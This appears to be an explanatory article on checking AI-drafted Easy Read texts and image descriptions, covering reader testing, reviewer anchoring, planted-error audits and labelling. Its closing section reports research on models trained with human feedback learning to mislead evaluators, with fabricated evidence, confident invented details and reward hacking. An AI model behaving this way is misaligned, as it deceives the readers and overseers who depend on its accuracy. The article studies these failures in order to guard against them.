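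Inclusion Europe also describes a slower method, in which the writer and people with intellectual disabilities read the difficult original together. The writer finds out what they understand, explains the rest, and then writes the new version, with or without their help. This gives them some access to the original, but only through the writer's explanation, so they will probably repeat any mistake the writer made in reading it.

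### Clear but false

If the leaflet mistakenly gave the landlord 14 days instead of 28, every tester could still understand the deadline and repeat it. The leaflet would pass the test, and tenants would ask for a rent reduction two weeks too early.

A text can also pass testing when it contains very little information. Šveřepa and El Amrani complain about Easy Read versions that announce that a document exists without explaining its contents. Such a text may be clear and contain no false statements. Testers could object that they learned nothing useful from it, but they could not say what was missing.

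Simplifying a text may also change its tone. In the 2024 comparison of five Easy Read documents with their standard versions, the Easy Read versions often used less empowering and inclusive language. People with intellectual disabilities are well placed to notice a patronising sentence, but they would need to see the standard version to learn that other readers had received a more respectful one.

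### Questions written from the source

Questions written from the source instead of the draft can expose some of these errors, as in the comprehension tests described earlier. Säuberli, Deilen and colleagues (2024) wrote their questions this way in *Digital Comprehensibility Assessment of Simplified Texts among Persons with Intellectual Disabilities*. They used 12 German texts, each in three versions: the original, a simplification by trained experts, and the output of mBART, an older language model they had trained for the task.

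Each text had one multiple-choice question about its main subject and three about details. The researchers wrote the questions from the original and the expert version, without looking at the automatic one. Because they knew the model sometimes dropped information, they gave each detail question an extra option, "Information does not appear in the text".

This was the correct option for nine of the 36 detail questions about the automatic versions, because the model had lost the answers. Säuberli and colleagues excluded those nine from the results for the automatic versions to avoid giving the model an unfair advantage. Where the automatic version gave a different answer from the original, they marked responses according to the automatic version. A publisher checking a leaflet should instead investigate every answer that has changed or disappeared.

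Suppose the question is "How long does your landlord have to fix the problem?" The source gives 28 days, but the draft gives 14.

| Tester's answer | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| 14 days | The tester understood the draft, and the draft is wrong |
| 28 days | The tester already knew the rule, or guessed |
| 7 days | The tester misunderstood the draft, or guessed |
| "It doesn't say" | The tester missed the sentence |

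A publisher who marked the answers against the draft would count "14 days" as correct. Someone who reads the source can find the error, either by marking the answers against it or by answering each question from both texts before the session. The second method takes less work and does not require testers to read a false deadline.

### Measuring comprehension

Säuberli and colleagues tested the texts on 18 people with intellectual disabilities, from an educational programme in Austria, and 18 people without, most of whom were current or former students. Each participant read 12 texts on a tablet over three sessions and never saw two versions of the same text. They rated how difficult each text was, and could then look at it again while answering the questions.

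The participants with intellectual disabilities answered 47.5% of the questions correctly, and the comparison group answered 92.8% correctly. Guessing would have given 25%. All 18 people in the comparison group answered the same 25 of the 48 questions correctly, so their answers to those questions could not show whether one version was harder than another. A publisher who tested Easy Read text only on colleagues could get similarly high scores and wrongly conclude that the text was easy for everyone.

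The results for the automatic versions also differed between the groups. Judging by their answers, these versions were between the originals and the expert versions in difficulty for people with intellectual disabilities, although the differences were small. For the comparison group, they were probably slightly harder than the originals. The researchers suggest that the comparison group may have been more sensitive to errors of grammar and meaning. If so, people with intellectual disabilities could overlook some garbled sentences that other readers would notice.

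Comprehension questions were the most reliable measure for people with intellectual disabilities, and their difficulty ratings were the least reliable. These readers tended to rate the automatically simplified texts as easier than the originals, but answered the questions about them only modestly better. This supports Inclusion Europe's advice not to ask testers whether a text is easy.

Reading speed was a poor measure of comprehension. Some testers with intellectual disabilities skimmed or skipped texts, so their group averaged 203 words per minute, compared with 168 for the comparison group. A few recorded speeds were in the thousands. These testers seemed to skip the originals more than either simplified version, so simplification may have encouraged them to keep reading. Because testers may skip parts of a draft, an organiser should not assume that someone who has highlighted nothing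 has read it all.

The mBART results are weak evidence about current AI. Säuberli and colleagues expected newer language models to do better and called for testing those models with the people who need simplified text.

### Does Easy Read help?

The evidence that Easy Read improves comprehension is weak even when people write it. The systematic review *Easy Read Health Information for People With Intellectual Disabilities* (Wilson, Irvine and colleagues, 2026) examined 29 studies published since 2006. The studies had between two and 60 participants with intellectual disabilities, with a median of seven. The median research quality score was 20 out of 39.

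The studies cited 20 different guidance documents, but nine of the 21 that described how Easy Read material was developed cited none. Methods of checking also varied. Some materials went through up to six drafts, while one panel unanimously approved its material without revisions. People with intellectual disabilities helped to write or review the material in 13 studies, but only three described their involvement from beginning to end. In nine studies, clinicians reviewed material in their own specialism.

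Two studies applied readability formulas to Easy Read texts and found average reading ages of 13 to 14. Wilson and colleagues cite research that recommends a reading age of 8. These formulas ignore layout and pictures, so they may overstate the difficulty, but some samples scored at university level.

Wilson and colleagues' review defines quality as how accessible and acceptable a text is, which does not include fidelity to the original. One of the studies still reported inaccuracies in Easy Read material, and two reported that it was incomplete. These low numbers don't show that errors and omissions are rare, because most of the checks in the review were about whether people could read the text or liked it.

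Many people with intellectual disabilities valued Easy Read, and some said it improved their understanding and confidence. Others were less impressed, and in one study some thought it belonged in the bin. None of the studies found a statistically significant gain in knowledge or change in behaviour that was clearly due to Easy Read.

The effect of a text is hard to separate from the effect of the person who helps someone read it. In a randomised study from 2018, knowledge scores improved significantly and the gains lasted six months, but supporters had helped participants during and after the intervention. Another study found that verbal help lowered comprehension in 17% of cases. An organiser testing a leaflet that people will read alone should therefore record which answers testers gave without help.

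Buell et al. (2019) separated the effects of simplified language and help from another person by randomly assigning 60 adults with intellectual disabilities to receive one, the other, both or neither. Simplified language made no significant difference to comprehension, and nor did help. Participants' language ability was a better predictor of how well they did. But the trial could easily have missed a useful effect. Assuming about 30 people read each kind of text, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.7 standard deviations, which is large for a change in wording, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one.

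These results mean that a publisher cannot assume a text is understandable just because it follows Easy Read rules, which makes testing each important document more valuable. They do not show that Easy Read is useless.

### The dispute over AI

The main argument for using AI is that Easy Read versions often arrive late or not at all. THIIS, a trade publication on independent living, reported Photosymbols' claim that important information often reaches people with learning disabilities weeks or months after everyone else. Some of them told the company they had given up looking for Easy Read versions. EasyMaker produces an Easy Read version with pictures in minutes.

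In *How to make easier news for people with a learning disability*, Kremer (2025) argues that no mainstream news provider is trying to reach Britain's 1.2 million adults with learning disabilities. One person he quotes has to ask their father what is going on, and gets the father's opinions too. Without an AI version, readers like this may rely on a relative's summary, which nobody checks either.

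In *AI Can Create Plain-Language and Easy-Read Versions of Every Written Material*, Rodgers, Microsoft's director of disability policy, writes that a fixed document cannot respond when a reader gets stuck. Someone reading a guide to benefits could ask a chatbot what "means-tested" means, and then ask for an example. Rodgers also calls human review of AI drafts "nonnegotiable". But the use of AI that Rodgers finds most promising is the hardest to review, because a specialist can check a draft before publication but not a chatbot's answer to a reader's private question.

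Rodgers used AI to make an Easy Read version of this article, and comparing the two shows how errors can survive in clear text.

| Original | AI-made Easy Read version | Change |
|---|---|---|
| A European law requires understandable product instructions and documentation | "A law says information must be easy to read, understand, and use" | Overgeneralisation |
| Human review is "nonnegotiable" | "People should review text made by AI" | A requirement becomes advice |
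| AI can be inaccurate, and some organisations oppose using it for accessible communication | Mentions bias, but neither of these points | Omission |
| Mentions SSI, an American benefit, without defining it | "a U.S. benefit for people with low income or few resources" | False explanation |

Supplemental Security Income (SSI) is for people who have both a low income and few resources, and who are also disabled, blind or at least 65. The Easy Read version defines SSI incorrectly, but the definition is short and clear, so testers would have little reason to highlight it. Comparing the two texts would not be enough to correct the error either, because the original does not define SSI.

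Šveřepa and El Amrani are more cautious about AI. The summary of their article says some organisations use it to write plain-language documents that don't always make sense. They expect the technology to improve but give no figures for how often it fails. They agree with the makers of EasyMaker that delays are harmful. When the Easy Read version of a public consultation comes out late, people with intellectual disabilities have less time to respond.

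Both sides therefore support human involvement. The enthusiasts have a financial interest in the technology, since Photosymbols sells EasyMaker and Rodgers works for a company that sells AI. More than 100 people with learning disabilities contributed to EasyMaker's development. Their involvement may well have improved its wording and pictures, but they have not tested the leaflets that a hospital later makes with it.

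Of the errors AI makes, testers are most likely to notice text that makes no sense. As models become more fluent, testers may report fewer problems even if the number of false statements stays the same. A publisher could mistake the drop in reports for an improvement in accuracy.

### Paying testers

Several organisations sell reader testing. My Life My Choice, a British self-advocacy group, recommends in *Easy Read* that customers make a draft with EasyMaker and check its accuracy, wording and pictures. For a fee, a person with a learning disability will then review the draft to check that it makes sense. The group aims to return documents within two weeks.

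Disability Equality Scotland's *Easy Read Creation and Checking* offers two services. In one, a professional assesses a document against Easy Read standards. In the other, a group of Easy Read users gives feedback and the charity edits the document in response. As the charity describes them, neither service includes comparing the document with its original, so a customer should arrange that separately.

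Two weeks is much longer than the few minutes EasyMaker takes. That would be too long for a warning about contaminated water, but not for a three-month consultation, especially if the organisation prepares the Easy Read version before publishing the original.

If publishers skip testing to save time, people with intellectual disabilities also lose paid work. Inclusion Europe regards experienced testers as experts and advises publishers to budget for their pay. El Amrani has edited Easy Read for more than 15 years and says the work gave him skills he can use in public speaking and on the boards of organisations. He and Šveřepa think AI could leave fewer jobs writing Easy Read but more text to review. That would create work for testers only if publishers paid for the reviews.

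### An order of work

Before a publisher tests a draft with readers, a reviewer should compare it with the original, for instance by listing the facts in each, and the writer should correct any errors. The Australian Government Style Manual tells writers to ask the original author whether a finished Easy Read draft has the right meaning. Without this check, testers may spend their time on sentences that the writer will have to replace, and may remember an error, such as a wrong deadline, after the session.

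In the housing example, the reviewer would notice the missing condition, and the writer would change "Tell your landlord" to "Write to your landlord" before reader testing. Testers might then say that "usually" is confusing. If the writer deletes it, the last sentence becomes "After 28 days, you can pay less rent." This is easier to read, but it promises a reduction that some tenants will not get.

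The reviewer therefore has to compare the edited text with the original again. This takes less time than the first review because the reviewer only has to check the changed sentences and those that depend on them. The writer might replace the last sentence with "After 28 days, most people can pay less rent. Some people cannot." This wording is also new, so testers should read it before the office prints the leaflet.

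The same applies to pictures. If a designer puts a photo of a telephone beside "Write to your landlord", a tenant who relies on the pictures may phone instead and lose the rent reduction, even though every sentence in the leaflet is correct.

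## Organising review by people who can check the source

A public body may have thousands of leaflets and image descriptions to compare with their sources, so it has to decide who checks which drafts, how they check them, and how to find out what they missed. The law requires images to have suitable text, but does not specifically require anyone to check that text against the image.

### What the rules require

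The usual legal standard, W3C's Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), requires an image to have a text alternative that "serves the equivalent purpose". According to W3C's *Understanding SC 1.1.1 Non-text Content (Level A)*, what meets this requirement depends on context. For example, a photo of two leaders shaking hands needs a fuller description on a website about diplomacy than in a news story.

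W3C's list of failures includes using a file name as alt text, leaving out information that an image conveys by colour, and not updating the text when the image changes. A correct description can therefore become a failure when a designer replaces the photo. Under this standard, "6 mg tablets" is not acceptable alt text for a label that reads 8 mg, whether a person or a model wrote the description.

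WCAG requires much less for simplified text. Its reading-level criterion is at AAA, the strictest of three levels, while most laws require only the middle level, AA. A public body can therefore comply with those laws without publishing any Easy Read.

In the United States, the Department of Justice's *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026) gave state and local governments another year to meet WCAG 2.1 AA. Those with populations of 50,000 or more now have until 26 April 2027, and smaller ones have until 26 April 2028. The deadline had not changed by November, when Sims (2026) called the timeline tight in *Extended ADA Title II deadline demands a focus on procurement*.

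The Department of Health and Human Services' *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026) made a similar change for organisations that receive its funding. According to the hospital association AHA (2026), those with 15 or more employees have until 11 May 2027 to comply, and smaller ones have until 10 May 2028.

Disappointment with AI was one reason for the first delay. The Department of Justice wrote that generative AI "does not yet reliably automate the remediation of inaccessible content at scale", but gave no error rates. The Department may still propose changing the requirements themselves. Governments still have their existing duty to make their services accessible.

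The European Accessibility Act has applied since 28 June 2025 (Agiledrop, *Web accessibility just got worse, a year into EAA enforcement*, 2026). It covers consumer services such as online shops, banking and e-books. It also requires banking information to be no more difficult than level B2 (upper intermediate), which is much harder than Easy Read.

### What compliance tools detect

WebAIM's annual scan of a million home pages uses a program called WAVE to flag images with no alt text, and alt text that is a file name, a word such as "image", or a repeat of nearby text. By these measures, alt text improved slightly between 2025 and 2026. In 2025, 55.5% of home pages had an image without alt text, and 13.4% of the images with alt text had questionable or repetitive wording. Wissiak, in *Unpacking the WebAIM Million report*, gives the 2026 figures as 53.1% and 10.8%. Over the same period, accessibility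 errors of all kinds rose from 51 to 56.1 per page, according to WebAIM's *Tolerating Inaccessibility* (2026).

AI drafts may account for some of the improvement in alt text, but the scan cannot show whether they do or whether the new text is true. WAVE would accept "6 mg tablets" because it does not compare the words with the picture. WebAIM warns that a page with no detected errors is not necessarily accessible. Gullo (2026), in *AI Is Breaking the Web Faster Than It's Fixing It*, estimates that automated tools catch at most about half of accessibility problems.

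Once someone fills a gap with an unchecked AI draft, compliance scans won't detect errors in the draft. A publisher that measures its progress only by these scans could therefore replace a known gap with an error it doesn't know about.

W3C also publishes the Authoring Tool Accessibility Guidelines (ATAG) for software used to make web pages. Under Guideline B.2.3, a program that supplies alt text while an author is working must let the author accept, change or reject the text before it goes into the page. This gives the author a chance to review the text, but doesn't prevent them from accepting thousands of descriptions without looking at the images.

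ATAG does not require programs to fill in missing alt text after the author has finished. Jan Richards, who helped draft the guidelines, explained in 2009 that doing so could mislead readers and checking tools into treating the text as written or approved by a person.

### Staff who approve what they cannot judge

University disability-services staff often have to describe figures from subjects they have never studied. Raees, Iwamoto and colleagues (2026) studied 12 of these staff in the United States for *How University Disability Services Professionals Write Image Descriptions for HCI Figures*. Each first worked without AI, with up to 50 minutes to describe four figures from a paper on human-computer interaction. They then described four figures from another paper using ChatGPT-4o, the free version in mid-2025.

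Everyone finished the second task within 20 minutes. Without AI, they all used the full 50 minutes, and two did not finish. Eleven experts in human-computer interaction then rated descriptions of 12 of the figures, without being told which had involved AI. On average, they rated the AI-assisted descriptions 4.27 out of 5 for accuracy, compared with 3.73 for the others. For completeness, the averages were 4.41 and 3.80.

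This is good evidence that ChatGPT helped these staff write better descriptions, but weaker evidence that they checked its work. About 65% of their prompts only asked for alt text, and fewer than 10% asked for improvements. Nobody gave the model the relevant part of the paper again to see whether the description matched it. The experiment did not include descriptions written by ChatGPT alone, so it does not show whether the staff added anything to the drafts.

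Some errors survived, as in the AI-assisted description of a figure that showed three classroom layouts, with yellow dots marking the positions of small lamps. The description put every dot near the centre of a group of desks. An expert noticed that some were at the far end, and that the text did not mention groups with several lamps. A reviewer could find these errors by looking carefully at the diagram, without knowing the subject.

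The staff's confidence would have been a poor guide to which descriptions needed a second check. For descriptions written without AI, higher confidence went with slightly lower expert ratings (a correlation of −0.33). For AI-assisted descriptions, confidence and ratings were almost unrelated (0.11). Years of experience did not predict the ratings either.

The comparison has other limits. Participants always worked without AI first, so practice may have helped them when they later worked with it. The experts saw each figure's caption and the paper's abstract but not the whole paper. No blind readers took part. An average rating does not show how many descriptions contained a serious error.

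### How a draft influences its reviewer

In an earlier experiment, Mack, Cutrell and colleagues tested several ways to write alt text in PowerPoint (*Designing Tools for High-Quality Alt Text Authoring*, 2021). People who started from an AI draft wrote significantly lower-quality descriptions than people who started from an empty box. Prompts that helped writers decide what to include led to better descriptions.

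The two results are compatible. Automatic captions in 2021 were often a few vague words, which may have led authors to write less than they would have on their own. ChatGPT-4o's drafts were detailed, and the disability-services staff were struggling to understand the figures. A draft can therefore improve on what a person would have written and still discourage them from looking for its mistakes.

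This second effect is a form of *anchoring*, in which an initial suggestion pulls a person's judgement towards it. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues measured it in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023) by asking 27 radiologists to classify breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Very experienced radiologists chose the correct category 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% of the time when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

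Classifying an X-ray is harder than reading a clear digit, so the effect is probably smaller for someone checking "6 mg" against a sharp photo. It could be large when the digit is blurred, because the draft then suggests to the reviewer which digit to see.

### Rare errors

Reviewers also miss more errors when errors are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed this in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), using a task similar to screening luggage. People missed the object they were looking for 7% of the time when half of the images contained it, and 30% of the time when only one image in 100 did.

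In a follow-up, *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007), Wolfe and colleagues concluded that people missed rare objects because they had become more willing to answer that nothing was there, not because they had become worse at seeing them. The same could happen to someone who has just approved 50 correct descriptions in a row, although these experiments did not involve checking text.

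Reviewers can therefore catch a smaller share of the errors when the model improves. If the error rate falls from 10% to 1% while the reviewer's detection rate falls from 90% to 70%, published errors still drop from 10 per 1,000 drafts to 3. But a publisher that assumed the reviewer still caught 90% would expect only one.

### Four ways to review a draft

No study appears to compare all four designs below for alt text or Easy Read, so the entries are judgements based on the evidence above.

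| Design | What happens | Best at finding | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write first | The reviewer describes the source before seeing the AI draft, then compares the two | Omissions and plausible misreadings | Mistakes the reviewer also makes |
| Edit the draft | The reviewer reads the draft and changes whatever seems wrong | Absurd or clumsy text | Plausible errors and omissions |
| Approve each claim | The reviewer marks each claim as true, false or unclear | False claims | Omissions |
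| Two independent reviewers | Two people check the draft without seeing each other's answers | Errors that one person overlooks | Errors that are hard for both |

Reviewers are best protected against anchoring if they write their own version before seeing the AI draft, but this is slow. The disability-services staff took at least two and a half times as long per figure without AI. Reviewers can get much of the benefit by first writing down only the details that could cause harm if wrong. For a photo of a medicine box, they could type the name, strength and warnings before the draft appears. If they type "8 mg" and the draft gives "6 mg", the software can show the conflict immediately. For a housing leaflet, they would list the deadlines, amounts and conditions in the original before opening the simplified version.

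Having reviewers approve each claim separately makes it harder for them to skim a paragraph and assume it is fine. It does not reveal omissions, so the form should end with a question such as "What does the reader need that is missing?"

Two people are independent reviewers only if neither can see the other's decision. A second reviewer who sees the first reviewer's green tick may anchor on it, as they would on the AI draft.

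### Reviewing 10,000 drafts

Suppose a county health department uses AI to write alt text for 10,000 images, including medicine labels, dosage charts and photos of clinics, and 400 of the drafts have a serious error, meaning one that would mislead or endanger a reader. A reviewer who finds 70% of these drafts misses 120. If a second reviewer has the same detection rate, and their misses are independent of the first's, they find 84 of those 120 and miss 36.

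The department gets this result only if it investigates every draft that either reviewer flags. If it corrects only the drafts that both flag, it will fix 49% of the errors (0.7 × 0.7), or 196, and leave 204, which is worse than using one reviewer. When the reviewers disagree, someone should look at the image again instead of treating the disagreement as a tied vote.

The reviewers may also struggle with the same errors. Suppose 300 of the errors are easy and each reviewer finds 90% of them, while the other 100 are hard and each reviewer finds only 10%. Each still finds 280 of the 400, or 70%, but together they miss 84 errors (3 easy and 81 hard) instead of 36.

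A third reviewer with the same knowledge would reduce the 84 only to about 73. A pharmacist might find many more of the hard errors if they involve medical terms, but if the problem is a blurred photo, the pharmacist would also need a sharper copy or the box itself.

### Estimating what both reviewers missed

The department can estimate the total number of errors from how much the reviewers' findings overlap, even though it does not know that the true number is 400. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations.

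Suppose both reviewers check a random sample of 1,000 drafts. Each finds 28 errors, and 20 of these are the same. The second reviewer has found 20 of the first reviewer's 28 errors, or about 71%. If the second reviewer found the same share of all the errors, their own 28 must be about 71% of the total:

estimated total = 28 × 28 ÷ 20 ≈ 39.

Together they found 36 different errors (28 + 28 − 20), so the estimate implies that they missed about three.

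This calculation assumes that the errors one reviewer finds are no easier for the other to find than the rest. The table compares this case with the mixture of easy and hard errors described above. Both samples contain 40 errors, and the numbers are rounded.

| | All errors equally hard to find | Some easy, some hard |
|---|---|---|
| Found by each reviewer | 28 | 28 |
| Found by both | 20 | 24 |
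| Found by at least one | 36 | 32 |
| Estimated total | 39 | 33 |
| Missed, according to the estimate | 3 | 1 |
| Actually missed | 4 | 8 |

In the second case, both reviewers find nearly all the easy errors, so their findings overlap more. This overlap makes the calculation overestimate how good they are at finding errors in general, because they miss most of the hard ones. Errors that neither reviewer could recognise don't affect the calculation. The estimate is therefore best treated as a minimum, and close agreement between reviewers doesn't prove that they have found nearly all the errors.

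### Planting errors

A publisher can measure detection more directly by planting errors. The health department could take 50 drafts that specialists have verified, put one error in each and mix them with the other drafts awaiting review. If a reviewer finds 35 of the errors, their estimated detection rate is 70%, though with a sample of only 50 the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to 81%.

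Planted errors can also test whether two reviewers tend to miss the same things. If each finds 70% of 50 planted errors and their misses are independent, both should miss the same four or five. If they both miss the same ten, the second review adds less protection than it would if their misses were independent.

The test is useful only if the planted errors resemble the model's real ones. The department should include omissions and plausible misreadings, and reuse errors that reviewers or readers have already found. It should also count how many correct drafts a reviewer flags.

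A reviewer who misses a planted error could approve it for publication, so the software should keep the altered drafts separate and restore the correct text automatically. Reviewers should know that some errors are planted, but not which ones.

The tests may improve the reviewers' work as well as measure it. In the 2007 experiments, short practice sessions with many targets and immediate feedback helped people keep finding targets when those targets became rare again. A department could start each shift with 20 practice drafts, half of them wrong, and show reviewers what they missed.

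Sims argues that procurement needs attention because of the American deadline. A public body could test a company's "human-reviewed" alt text service with planted errors before signing a contract, because you can't tell from the phrase alone how many errors the reviewers find.

### Choosing what to review

If each check takes two minutes, one reviewer needs about 333 hours to check all 10,000 drafts and finds 280 errors, or one every 1.2 hours. A second reviewer, whose misses are independent of the first's, needs another 333 hours and finds 84 more, or one every four hours.

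Suppose 2,000 of the images are high-stakes, such as medicine labels and dosage charts, where errors are most likely to hurt someone. These images contain half of the errors because of their small print. A second review of these images alone takes 67 hours and finds 42 of the 60 errors left after the first review, or one every 1.6 hours. That leaves 18 errors.

The department has to identify high-stakes images from the images themselves or the pages they appear on. If it relies on the AI drafts, a medicine label described as "a white box on a table" will go to the low-priority group because of the error that reviewers most need to find.

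A department that cannot review everything could check all 2,000 high-stakes drafts and a random 300 of the other 8,000. In this example, those 300 would contain seven or eight serious errors, and a reviewer would find about five. Dividing five by the 70% detection rate and scaling up to all 8,000 drafts gives an estimate of about 190 errors, close to the true figure of 200.

An estimate from so few errors is rough, but it can show that a supposedly low-risk group needs attention. For example, reviewers might find that photos of clinics often include signs with opening hours, which the model often misreads. This works only if reviewers choose the sample at random. If they pick drafts that look suspicious, they may find more errors, but they cannot use the result to estimate how many remain.

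If reviewers detect 70% of serious errors, finding none in the sample of 300 is still consistent with an error rate of up to about 1.4%, or around 110 serious errors in the 8,000 drafts.

### Labels that describe the check

The American Foundation for the Blind's *Beyond Alt Text* (2025) asks platforms to disclose when AI has written alt text. Richards similarly proposed, in a 2009 draft of ATAG, that programs mark automatically generated text wherever the file format allowed it.

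Readers cannot reliably tell whether a description was written with AI. In the study by Raees and colleagues, even experts who could see the figures attributed 45% of the AI-assisted descriptions to people alone, and 42% of the descriptions written without AI to AI alone.

The label "AI-generated" alone is of limited use, because it covers both a draft that nobody has read and one that a pharmacist has compared with the box. "Human-reviewed" is also vague, since the reviewer may have checked only the grammar. A better label might read, "AI draft. A pharmacist checked the name, strength and warnings against this photo on 3 December 2026. Nobody checked the other details." The date would also help staff notice if someone replaced the photo after the check.

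Hearing this after every image would waste a screen reader user's time. The publisher could put the details behind a link or on a page about how it makes its descriptions, and keep a short warning beside high-stakes images that nobody has checked.

The label on an Easy Read leaflet needs to list the check against the original separately from reader testing, because readers can approve a sentence that is clear but false. The label should also be easy to read, for example: "A computer helped to write this. Ana from the housing office checked that it is true. People with learning disabilities checked that it is clear."

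### Corrections for readers who cannot see the error

AFB also wants readers to be able to flag errors and ask for more information. A "Report an error" button helps only people who know or suspect that something is wrong. Readers could use an "Ask a person to check this" button to request a review of information that matters to them, without having to say what is wrong.

The reply to a request for a check has to arrive in time to be useful. Someone about to take a tablet cannot wait until the next working day, so the page should also give a pharmacist's phone number. The Department of Justice acknowledges that its extension may leave people asking for accessible documents and waiting for them. An understaffed checking service could cause similar delays.

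People with intellectual disabilities may find a form as difficult as the original document. A phone number and a named contact would make it easier to ask questions, and staff should check the leaflet when someone asks a question such as "Do I have to phone or write?" If several people ask the same thing, the simplified text may have left out the answer.

Sighted visitors could report errors too, but they rarely see alt text. A website could offer a "Show image descriptions" option that displays the text beside each picture. A nurse could then notice that a description gives the wrong strength for a medicine, even if no blind reader has questioned it.

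When the department confirms an error, it should look for others like it. If the model misread one label because of glare across the digits, reviewers should recheck every photo from the same session. The department should also contact people who may have relied on the false text, if it can, because someone who has already written down "6 mg" may not see that the text now says "8 mg".

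## Training and supervising models when the raters cannot check

Developers use people's judgements both to correct finished descriptions and simplifications and to train the models that write them. If those people cannot compare the text with its source, training can reward errors they fail to notice.

### How training on ratings works

The usual method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which has three stages:

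1. People compare pairs of outputs and choose the better one, or give each output a score.
2. The developer trains a second model, called a *reward model*, to predict these judgements.
3. The developer adjusts the original model so that its outputs score higher with the reward model.

If a rater values description A at *v*<sub>A</sub> and description B at *v*<sub>B</sub>, the standard assumption is that they choose A with probability

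1 / (1 + e<sup>−β(*v*<sub>A</sub> − *v*<sub>B</sub>)</sup>),

where β is higher for raters who choose more consistently. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, cite a proof that with enough comparisons from raters who see everything, these probabilities reveal which outputs are really best. They then consider a rater who sees only part of the situation and guesses the rest. In that case *v* is the rater's estimate, and training favours whatever seems best to the rater.

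Suppose a blind rater compares the descriptions "a tin with a label I can't read" and "a tin of chopped tomatoes". The second sounds more useful even if the tin contains peaches.

Lang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, if this kind of training produces a model that is not the best one, the model will show at least one of two faults. In *deceptive inflation*, its work looks better than it is, as when a software assistant hides an error message. In *overjustification*, it does something wasteful to make a good impression, such as filling the screen with unnecessary logs. Neither fault requires an intention to deceive. A confident guess at an illegible dose would be deceptive inflation, and a long description that wastes the listener's time could be overjustification.

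### When an invented detail pays

A toy example shows how the incentive to invent details depends on the detection rate. Suppose a rater adds 1 point for each extra detail in a description but takes off 6 if they discover that the detail is false. With a detection rate of *d*, an invented detail changes the score by 1 − 6*d* points on average, so inventing details raises the average score if the rater catches fewer than one in six.

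The table applies this to three false statements about a tin that a blind rater is holding. The detection rates are invented.

| Invented detail | Detection rate | Average points |
|---|---|---|
| The tin is as big as a bucket | 95% | −4.70 |
| The tin has a ring pull | 50% | −2.00 |
| The label is red | 2% | +0.88 |

The average detection rate is 49%, the same as in the grocery experiment and well above one in six. But training would discourage only the first two inventions and encourage the third, so the remaining errors would be those that no one can detect by touch.

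A larger penalty might not help, because raters also reject some true details. The penalty would have to exceed 50 points (1 ÷ 0.02) before including the red label lowered the model's expected score. If raters wrongly reject 4% of true details, as participants did with correct answers in the grocery experiment, any penalty above 25 points (1 ÷ 0.04) would make including true details lower the expected score too. The model would then do best by saying almost nothing. A penalty can discourage false details without discouraging true ones only if raters reject the false ones more often.

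The same problem affects simplified text. Deleting "in writing" from a housing leaflet makes a sentence shorter and easier to read, but it also removes a condition. If testers reward clarity and cannot tell that the condition is missing, they will consistently score the shortened sentence higher.

### Training models to convince people

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary training has this effect on real people, using two tasks with known answers. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem.

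The models were small, with Llama 2 7B answering the questions and DeepSeek-Coder 7B writing the programs. For the questions, the researchers tried one reward model based on people's evaluations of similar arguments and another based on general preferences from the public website Chatbot Arena. They rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people usually check programs with a few simple tests.

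Thirty-five experienced readers then had three minutes to judge each answer, with access to the passage. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. They did not know whether an output came from before or after RLHF.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong judgements, before → after | Wrong outputs detected, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 59.0% → 34.9% |
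| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 53.3% → 29.8% |
| Programs, simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 70.4% → 52.1% |

After training, the models' answers and programs were barely more correct, but people approved them more often. In the first setup, the readers did worse than chance.

The evaluators spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they were not putting in less effort. When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for actually being correct, the models' remaining errors misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward was responsible.

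Both versions of the question-answering model made up evidence, but the trained version's was more convincing. In one case, it supported a wrong answer with false statistics, which an evaluator cited as a reason to agree. The trained version also contradicted itself less. These changes would be particularly harmful in image descriptions, because contradictions and absurdities are among the few signs of error a blind reader can detect.

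The evaluators had the source but not enough time, so they were more like hurried reviewers than blind raters. Blind raters have less evidence and might be easier to mislead, but the experiment did not test this. The models are also old, so the percentages do not describe current systems.

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) examines whether training contributes to invented references and calls the work by Wen and colleagues the closest earlier result. Replacing human raters with an AI judge does not necessarily solve the problem. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), the accuracy of models trained on ordinary AI feedback eventually collapsed. Developers cannot tell when such a decline begins without known answers, but for image descriptions they can detect it by having sighted reviewers check a sample during training.

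### Training on sighted people's ratings

Sighted raters can catch the red label, but they may prefer descriptions that suit sighted people. *Sightation Counts* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which blind and sighted readers differed significantly on which content in a chart description was most useful. The researchers therefore divided the work between the two groups.

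Two AI models wrote four descriptions for each of about 5,000 school science diagrams. Thirty sighted people rated the descriptions of 998 diagrams for accuracy, informativeness, brevity and diversity, and the researchers used these ratings to train smaller models. Eight blind or low-vision teachers from schools for the blind then compared pairs of descriptions on qualities that can be judged without sight, including how useful the descriptions would be for answering questions about the diagram.

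After the training, the teachers' average ratings rose by 0.49 standard deviations for a model with 2 billion parameters but fell by 0.17 for one with 7 billion. When the researchers also gave the trained models questions and answers about the diagram to guide the description, both did better than the original models without this help, by 0.36 and 0.58 standard deviations. These estimates are rough because there were only eight teachers.

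Most of the training pairs taught the models which omissions were worse. Raters picked the best sentence in each description. The researchers then made two versions of the description, one without that sentence and one without another sentence chosen at random, and marked the version that kept the best sentence as preferable. The versions were similar in length, so the models could not succeed just by writing more.

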